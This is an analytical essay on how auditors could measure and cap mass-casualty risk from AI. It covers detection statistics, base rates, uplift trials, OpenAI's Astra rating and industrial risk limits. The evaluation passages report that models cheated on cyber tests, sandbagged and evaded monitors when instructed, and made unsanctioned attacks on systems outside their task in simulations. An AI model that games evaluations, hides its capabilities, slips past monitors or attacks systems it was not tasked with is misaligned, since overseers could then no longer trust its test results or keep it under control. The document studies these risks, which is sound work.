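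An even better method would be for OpenAI to give each new safeguard to a random half of its users first. This would remove the confounding but bring back random variation. Over a full year, each half would have about 54,000 expected deaths. A 1% effect would be a difference of 540 deaths, against typical random variation of about 330, so the result could easily be inconclusive. A 5% effect would be a difference of 2,700 and would be obvious. OpenAI could hardly justify withholding a promising safeguard from half its users for a year, but it might be able to stagger a release over a month, which would probably reveal only effects larger than about 5%.

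### Relative risk and the courts

Epidemiologists usually express effects like these as a relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If the exposure really causes the difference, the share of harm among exposed people that is due to it is the attributable fraction:

(RR − 1) / RR

The attributable fraction is about 1% when the relative risk is 1.01, 50% when it is 2, and 67% when it is 3.

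Some courts look for a relative risk above 2 because a claimant in a civil case must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the exposure caused more than half of the cases among exposed people, and nothing distinguishes the claimant's case from the others, it probably caused the claimant's. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US federal appeals court required evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts accept a lower relative risk if there is other evidence about the claimant, such as the absence of other causes.

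This rule can give a strange result for a harm that is widespread but mostly has other causes. If ChatGPT raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause 1,080 deaths a year, but the chance that it caused any particular user's suicide would be only 1%. OpenAI would win every case decided on statistics alone. The same 1,080 deaths could also come from a doubling of risk (a relative risk of 2) in a small group, such as people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and an average across all users would conceal it. How the risk is distributed matters to auditors as well as courts, because AI could be safe for most adults and still cause many deaths among the rest.

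The attributable fraction can also be too low. It is calculated from a net effect, so if a chatbot caused 3,000 suicides and prevented 3,000 others, the relative risk would be 1 and the attributable fraction zero. The suicides it caused would still count under a law whose only test was whether a model had contributed to more than 50 deaths, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the model would also want to know about those it prevented. The formula also misses deaths that an exposure brings forward. If a chatbot led someone to die in March who would otherwise have died in October, the yearly count would be the same.

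### Harms too rare to count

For biological and chemical attacks, the problem is that there have been so few events. As far as is publicly known, no terrorist group or cult has killed more than 50 people with a biological or chemical weapon since 1980. If serious injuries count toward the 50, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway probably qualifies, since it killed 14 people and sent thousands to hospital. The same cult's earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto might also qualify, as might the deliberate contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984, which made 751 people ill but killed none. That makes zero to three events in 46 years.

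Governments have killed far more people with chemical weapons. Iraq's attack on Halabja in 1988 killed thousands, and the sarin attack on Ghouta in Syria in 2013 killed at least hundreds. SB 53 excludes only the lawful activity of the US federal government, so an auditor would have to include attacks by foreign states in the base rate, even though a chatbot seems much less likely to make a difference to an army than to a cult.

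Billion-dollar cyberattacks are more frequent. At least five since 2017 have passed that mark on some estimate:

- the NotPetya malware of 2017, which the White House thought had cost about $10 billion
- the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which cost its owner about $3 billion
- the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025
- the attack on Jaguar Land Rover later that year
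- the Binance theft of 2026

That is one every two years, but the rate depends on what is counted. Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses were a little over $260 million, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the whole economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. An auditor who counted only property that was clearly lost might keep only the two cryptocurrency thefts, which would make the base rate one every five years.

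Statisticians can use the "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never happened. If it hasn't happened in *n* years, they can exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. For example, an event with a true rate of 0.3 a year has about a 5% chance of not occurring in ten years, so ten years without one exclude only rates above about 0.3 a year. The 46 years without a terrorist attack that killed more than 50 people with these weapons exclude only rates above about one every 15 years. Showing from the record alone that such attacks happen less than once a century would take 300 years without one.

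Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. Suppose billion-dollar attacks happen once every five years on average, and AI doubles the rate. Over 40 years, an auditor would expect 8 attacks at the old rate and 16 at the new one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the auditor would need to see at least 14 attacks before concluding that the rate had risen, because 13 or more would occur by chance 6% of the time at the old rate. At the doubled rate, the chance of seeing 14 or more in 40 years is only 73%. An 80% chance of detecting the change would take about 45 years, based on exact Poisson probabilities, which suit small counts. A standard approximation gives 40 years.

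Larger increases show up much sooner:

| Increase from one event every five years | Years of data needed | Events needed to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | About 45 | 15 |
| Threefold | About 15 | 7 |
| Fivefold | About 5.5 | 4 |
| Tenfold | About 1.5 | 2 |

*Each row allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase.*

These figures are optimistic, since they assume that the old rate is known exactly and that nothing else changes, which is implausible over 45 years. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the auditor's answer would apply to models that nobody had used for decades. A tenfold increase would call for a response much sooner, because two attacks within 18 months would be a reason to act even if nobody could yet prove what caused them.

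One way around the shortage is to count smaller events and extrapolate. Suppose 50 cyberattacks a year cost more than $10 million each. If attacks become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, two a year should exceed $1 billion. If they become ten times rarer, one should exceed it every two years. Both assumptions might fit the smaller attacks reasonably well, so two auditors could use the same data and differ by a factor of four. Insurers' detailed claims data could narrow this gap because it covers medium-sized losses that companies never make public. For biological and chemical attacks, police and intelligence agencies have equivalent data on plots that failed or that they stopped. Those files would show how many people try and where they get stuck, which is where a model's help would matter most.

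### The autumn 2026 cyberattacks

Common cyberattacks are a useful contrast because their rate can change unmistakably within weeks. Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to the country's Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 for September. Reports therefore rose from about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in early October, a fivefold increase that random variation could not plausibly explain.

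If AI were responsible for the entire increase, the attributable fraction formula would assign it about 80% of the October reports. But none of the sources estimates AI's share, and all are tentative about its role. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, a Japanese expert says that recent incidents "appear to involve" it, and Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* says that its spread "may be contributing".

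One attack can also lead to many reports. The Straits Times describes a ransomware attack on a cloud provider that disabled services for 495 companies and public bodies. If a criminal stole data from a provider like that, hundreds of its clients might each have to file a report, and one intrusion could account for much of the October total. A private count of cyber incidents in Japan, cited in TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting, reached only 193 for all of October, 138% higher than in September. Both counts rose, but an auditor would estimate a very different effect from each.

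Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more attacks using autonomous AI tools since September, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers rely on old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and the rise coincided with the appearance of free tools that security staff use to test their own networks. AI's role is more credible here than in Japan because the NCSC identified the kind of tool involved. But the accounts of its statement give no number that an auditor could compare with earlier months, only "several" incidents and a marked increase.

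The NCSC's annual figures don't provide a firm baseline either. The agency handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* gives only 80 for the following year, which would be a steep fall just before the autumn rise. But in April 2026 the head of the NCSC said the rate had stayed at about four a week since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Six months at that rate would make about 104 attacks, so the two figures can't both be right unless the NCSC changed what it counts.

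Japan's commission could easily publish the number of separate intrusions as well as the number of reports, and the NCSC could easily publish monthly counts under one fixed definition. AI's share is harder to establish, because the victims' investigators and the AI companies each hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, scores the riskiest accounts it finds partly by the hacking techniques their users request. Matching its records with the dates and methods of known break-ins would give a minimum number of attacks that involved its models.

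Developers' logs would give only a minimum count of AI-assisted attacks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the attackers use cheap open models or illegal resellers of access, which limits what those logs can reveal. Even complete logs would establish only that attackers used AI, not that they would have attacked less without it. Establishing that would require knowing how many intrusions the same criminals could have managed by hand, which is easier to study in an experiment than from real attacks.

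## Predicting mass harm from tests before release

To apply a mass-harm threshold before a release, a developer has to test what a model can do and then infer what would happen if many people had access to it. Outsiders can often repeat the tests, but the inference from a test score to a number of casualties is much weaker.

### From a harm to a pass mark

It takes five steps to turn an amount of harm into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, contains most of a worked example for biology:

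1. A harm scenario. A small group with basic training makes a known pathogen and causes mass casualties.
2. The step that currently stops such a group. OpenAI's hypothesis is that a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how needed to work out why an experiment failed.
3. The capability that would remove the obstacle, which is giving a novice the kind of troubleshooting advice an expert would give.
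4. A proxy test. One of OpenAI's is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong.
5. A pass mark. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

Astra scored 56%. Two auditors could rerun the questions and agree on the score, but they might well disagree about the second step. If OpenAI has picked the wrong obstacle, the score is weak evidence about casualties.

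Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think developers have picked the wrong one. They argue that safety assessments overrate the importance of unwritten know-how, and point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry well enough to make a bomb. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged the models' laboratory guidance accurate. This is a reasonable challenge to the second step, but they did not have novices follow the guidance, so its accuracy is only evidence that a novice could succeed.

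Scoring also leaves room for disagreement. On a 60-question test of know-how with a pass mark of 80%, Astra got 63% if its refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. That is the cautious choice, but an auditor who counted refusals as wrong would put Astra below the pass mark. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would settle the disagreement, and OpenAI already does this for some tests of more advanced capabilities.

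Astra passed three of the four tests for OpenAI's "High" level in biology, though OpenAI thinks two of the three may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Astra failed all four tests for the "Critical" level. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting pass marks for three of these. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the marks. On the fourth, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary mark of 0.600, which also came from expert advice.

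Scores can also be too high or too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and deliberate underperformance would make it look less capable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. The result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly, but it isn't evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests, since Astra had been told to underperform in this experiment.

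In cybersecurity, the first step may be the weakest. One of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for Astra is an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could be far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in the company's definition of severe harm.

### Attempts, success and severity

Passing a test means that a model could remove an obstacle. To estimate how much harm would follow, someone has to multiply three numbers:

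expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to carry out a mass poisoning and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a new model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, the expected number rises to 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If each success kills 1,000 people, the model raises expected deaths from 10 to 30 a year.

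The trouble is that nobody knows these inputs well. Suppose each could be ten times too high or ten times too low:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.03 | 30 | 30,000 |

The highest estimate is a million times the lowest. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each tenfold range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, the result's 95% interval is about 0.6 to 1,600 deaths a year. The top of that interval is still nearly 3,000 times the bottom, so one auditor could call the risk negligible and another intolerable.

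Estimates of how much a model multiplies risk are more reliable than estimates of total deaths. If a model triples the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else, it triples expected deaths, whatever the number of attempts or the deaths per success. An auditor may therefore be able to defend the claim that a model triples the risk without knowing whether the starting point is 1 death a year or 1,000. But checking a threshold expressed in deaths requires estimating the total. A model that makes attacks easier could also tempt more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts as well as tripling the chance of success, expected deaths would rise sixfold.

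### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Researchers have started to build this calculation in more detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give their numbers, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. Others came from language models imitating experts. They linked the estimates to scores on two hacking benchmarks and ran simulations that carried the uncertainty in these estimates through to the final result.

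This is much better than simply asserting that a risk is low, because an auditor can see which assumption matters most and change it. The simulation is easy to rerun, but the expert estimates are harder to repeat, and a second panel could give different numbers for the same benchmark score.

For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Individual forecasts varied widely.

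If the experts' estimates are right, the rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. But there is reason to be wary of those estimates. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, and the researchers found that a model available in April 2025 had already done so. Most were therefore wrong by at least five years about the part of the forecast that could be checked, though their estimates for epidemics could still be right.

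### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures one of the inputs directly. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. If researchers assign people at random and the groups are large enough, existing differences in skill should roughly even out.

Anthropic ran a small trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models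 on laboratory tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus.

| Trial | Outcome | Without models | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average score of a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | | | 4.2 (2.6 to 6.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the whole laboratory workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 (about 0.2 to 2.8) |
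| Hong and colleagues | Success in a typical laboratory task | | | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.6) |

*The interval in the third row is a standard approximation from the numbers of people who succeeded. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after the trial.*

Models helped novices a lot on written tests and much less in the laboratory. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from models in completing the laboratory workflow, though people with models did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. These results are the best evidence so far that OpenAI was right to treat laboratory skill as an obstacle. They are also a reason for caution about proxy tests, since a high score on written questions may not carry over to a novice's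 laboratory work.

The laboratory result does not prove safety. Only nine people finished the workflow, five without models and four with them, so the trial can't rule out that models nearly triple the chance of success. In the invented example above, a tripling was the difference between 10 and 30 expected deaths a year. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Astra is considerably more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion about Astra's biological capabilities.

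A larger trial of the same kind would help only up to a point. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and no one could ethically ask 16,000 people to attempt a real attack. Trials therefore have to use harmless tasks that are easy enough for some people to complete, and someone has to argue that uplift on those tasks resembles uplift on a real attack. Volunteers who are paid for a few weeks may also give up sooner than a committed terrorist, or use the model less skilfully. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

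### What the model is compared with

Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's tests of help to novices in biology use the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, and Anthropic has used the AI models available in 2023.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with a chatbot from 2023, and 30% with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, which are OpenAI's baseline, but raises it by only half compared with the 2023 chatbot, which is Anthropic's. If both companies required extra safeguards whenever a model at least doubled the success rate, only OpenAI would need them on the same evidence.

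The 2021 baseline is more cautious because it counts all the help that AI has added since then, but a trial can no longer easily reproduce it. Hong and colleagues compared models against internet access in 2025, which matches neither company's baseline. A 2023 baseline is easier to reproduce if a developer keeps its old models running, but it treats whatever those models could already do as acceptable. The year a company chooses matters less to an auditor than whether the company keeps using the same one.

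### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision to release Astra is the best case so far for studying how a company gets from tests to a judgement about severe harm. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

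"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard at this stage because it lets a company act before it finishes testing. OpenAI tightened its security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The automated tests did not settle the question. OpenAI had already retired the tests it used for the High level because models had saturated them. On a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, but the flaws were old enough that it might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI made a new test from 20 flaws that became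 public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then gave Astra more realistic targets while company experts watched. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

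An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. But neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

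OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and its explanation follows the first of the two conditions. An auditor could dispute the rating because the condition requires "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular's finding suggests that testers also differ on what "hardened" means. Another auditor could reply that Irregular also found serious flaws in phones and databases, and that a model that can defeat a current browser will probably defeat many other systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which seems right. If a company under more commercial pressure had chosen the other reading, proving it wrong would have been difficult.

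### The UK institute's December findings

AISI published stronger evidence on 1 December, three months after Astra's release. Its test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI first saw a model complete its much easier network in April, and that model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

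Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. These results are ample evidence that the capability is real, although 12 successes in 12 runs are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

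AISI's test is much weaker evidence about the chance of success in the formula for expected harm. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no real users. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as an uplift trial would.

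Some differences between the test and real attacks could instead make the results understate what AI can do. AISI describes the results as a minimum and thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

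The cost may matter as much as the success rate. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with the older model. At those prices, money would hardly limit the number of attempts. The main limit would be whether attackers can access the model without its safeguards, which AISI's test was not designed to measure.

### What OpenAI's rules required

OpenAI halted some of its development work, as the Preparedness Framework requires at the Critical level. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

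| Framework at Critical | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks; restarted the largest run on 28 August; continued smaller work under stricter controls |
| Have safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated and encrypted Astra, monitored its use of tools, and paused work that did not comply |
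| Minimise the risk of severe harm "sufficiently" before release | Added safeguards, limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, judged the result sufficient, and released Astra on 3 September |

Whether this complied depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, continuing any training broke the rule. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had new requirements in place before it restarted the largest run. It could add that it didn't rate Astra Critical until four days after that restart. This last defence is the least attractive, because it would let a company avoid any halt by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready. The framework also calls for extra safeguards when a model is only forecast to reach Critical, which suggests that OpenAI saw this problem.

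The reason for the two-week pause is also unclear. OpenAI wrote in September that it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen its systems. But Fortune reports that the company told journalists in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident. An auditor would need the company's internal records to determine whether the Critical rule caused the pause.

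### What outsiders could check

Outside testers were able to confirm that Astra was dangerous. Irregular tested it before release and AISI tested it afterwards, both on targets they chose themselves. They disagreed with OpenAI about details such as what counts as a hardened target, but all three found Astra much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders could not fully check whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, because its reasoning is in an internal Safeguards Report and the system card contains only a summary. The company says the full report includes details that might help attackers, which is a fair reason not to publish all of it. But even the full report may not contain an estimate that an auditor could check, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to quantify the remaining risk.

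The figures OpenAI did publish can't fill the gap. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection that might catch the attacker, so the true figure could be far lower. To predict the harm, an auditor would need to know how often all the layers fail together, how many people would keep trying, and how much damage they could do before OpenAI stopped them.

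The risk that Astra might cause harm on its own initiative is even harder to assess. In a simulation that gave models an opportunity to attack systems outside their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 9 September, it added a note to the system card cautioning that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the simulations were different, but an auditor who had seen only OpenAI's results would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had seen only AISI's.

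*Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI still judged the combined safeguards sufficient. That may have been correct, but OpenAI had not published an estimate of the remaining risk that outsiders could compare with a limit, or enough information for them to calculate the risk themselves.

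## Deciding how likely is too likely

A company cannot decide whether to release a model based on severity alone. Suppose two models could each help someone carry out an attack that kills 60 people. The chance of such an attack is 1 in 100 a year with the first model and 1 in 10 million with the second. Both attacks would exceed SB 53's figure of 50, but few people would want the same decision about both models. The company also needs a limit on likelihood, as other dangerous industries have had for decades.

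### Limits in other industries

The closest match to SB 53's threshold comes from British industrial safety. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as one chemical works. If 500 sites were all at the limit, Britain could expect one such accident every ten years.

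Even when a site is below the limit, British law requires its risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The company must keep reducing them until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a £2 million barrier would cut the frequency of a 50-death accident from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years, the barrier would save an average of 0.1 lives. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the barrier would cost ten times its benefit, and the company could probably justify not building it.

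Nuclear regulators set limits for both the risk of death and a proxy for it. In Britain, a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. Core damage doesn't always kill anyone, but engineers can calculate its frequency without estimating how a radioactive cloud would spread.

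The historical record is worse than that benchmark. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five have had severe core damage, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is a little unfair, since the three Fukushima failures had the same cause and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the NRC never licensed. But the gap is still a reason to distrust calculated frequencies, even in an industry with good data.

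Regulators needed a long record of crashes to derive aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight-hours, and regulators attributed roughly a tenth of them to failures of aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

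### Frequency-severity curves

A single limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people treats an accident with 60 deaths the same as one with 6,000. Regulators can avoid this with a frequency-severity curve, or F/N curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people.

HSE's limit is one point on such a graph. A common way to extend it is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths:

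F = 0.01 / N

This gives limits of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 50,000 for 500. Some regulators use a steeper line because they think the public minds one accident with 500 deaths more than ten accidents with 50 each. If an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely, the limit for 500 deaths becomes 1 in 500,000.

Suppose a chemical site has three possible accidents: one that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year; one that kills 60, at 1 in 10,000; and one that kills 300, at 1 in 20,000. To draw the curve, an analyst takes each death toll and adds the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least that many people.

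| Deaths (at least) | Frequency at the site | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,540 a year | 1 in 1,000 | Within the limit |
| 60 | 1 in 6,670 a year | 1 in 6,000 | Within the limit |
| 300 | 1 in 20,000 a year | 1 in 30,000 | Over the limit |

The site would meet HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, but the full curve shows that the worst accident is too likely. A law like SB 53, with its single figure of 50, would miss this even if legislators added a maximum likelihood.

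Copying a curve from another industry would not settle where to put the limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found large differences in the limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Commission considered 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office's figure for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. The company in the earlier example has a model that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk is equal to the British transport limit, ten times the extended HSE line, and 100,000 times the Swiss limit.

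The limit must also specify whether it applies to each model or to all models together, and to each type of risk or to all types combined. If each AI model could have a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, and 50 such models were on the market, the total could reach 1 in 100 a year. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, which were later replaced with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. That was roughly the old total, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from blast. An AI company with one limit for all risks could trade cyber risk against biological risk in the same way.

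### What makes these limits checkable

Engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, using the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure. No one could check the limit by watching aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that an aircraft met it.

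Suppose pressure in a chemical tank surges once every ten years, and each of two safety valves fails to open 1 time in 100. If the valves fail independently, the tank bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once every 100,000 years on average. But if 5% of valve failures have a shared cause that disables both valves, such as a bad batch, the tank bursts about six times as often. Two analysts may disagree about the 5%, but it is a single number that they can look up or investigate.

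HSE publishes failure rates for tanks, pipes and valves, so a company can't easily invent its own. Analysts also use standard methods to combine the rates. Operators of the most hazardous British sites must send a safety report to the regulator, which can stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

Even so, independent analysts can get very different answers. Around 2000, seven teams in a European project called ASSURANCE analysed the same ammonia storage site. They mostly agreed on which hazards were serious but gave very different frequencies for the same accidents. When analysts disagree like this, the regulator's power to reject an analysis determines whose estimate counts. Review can also fail, as it did before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond to a flight-control fault within seconds,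 and the US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

AI companies have some of the inputs for a similar calculation, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or how quickly staff ban an abusive account. They lack failure rates published by a neutral body, an agreed way to combine those rates, and a regulator that has to accept the result before a release.

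### Arguments over numerical limits for AI

Numerical limits on risk would apply directly to what the public cares about. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with only capability thresholds may restrict a harmless capability, or tolerate much more risk in one area than in another. With a risk threshold, it could compare the risks of cyberattacks and pandemics in the same units. It would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable before seeing the results, which matters because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to accept whatever risk it finds. A regulator that set a limit on risk could also let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

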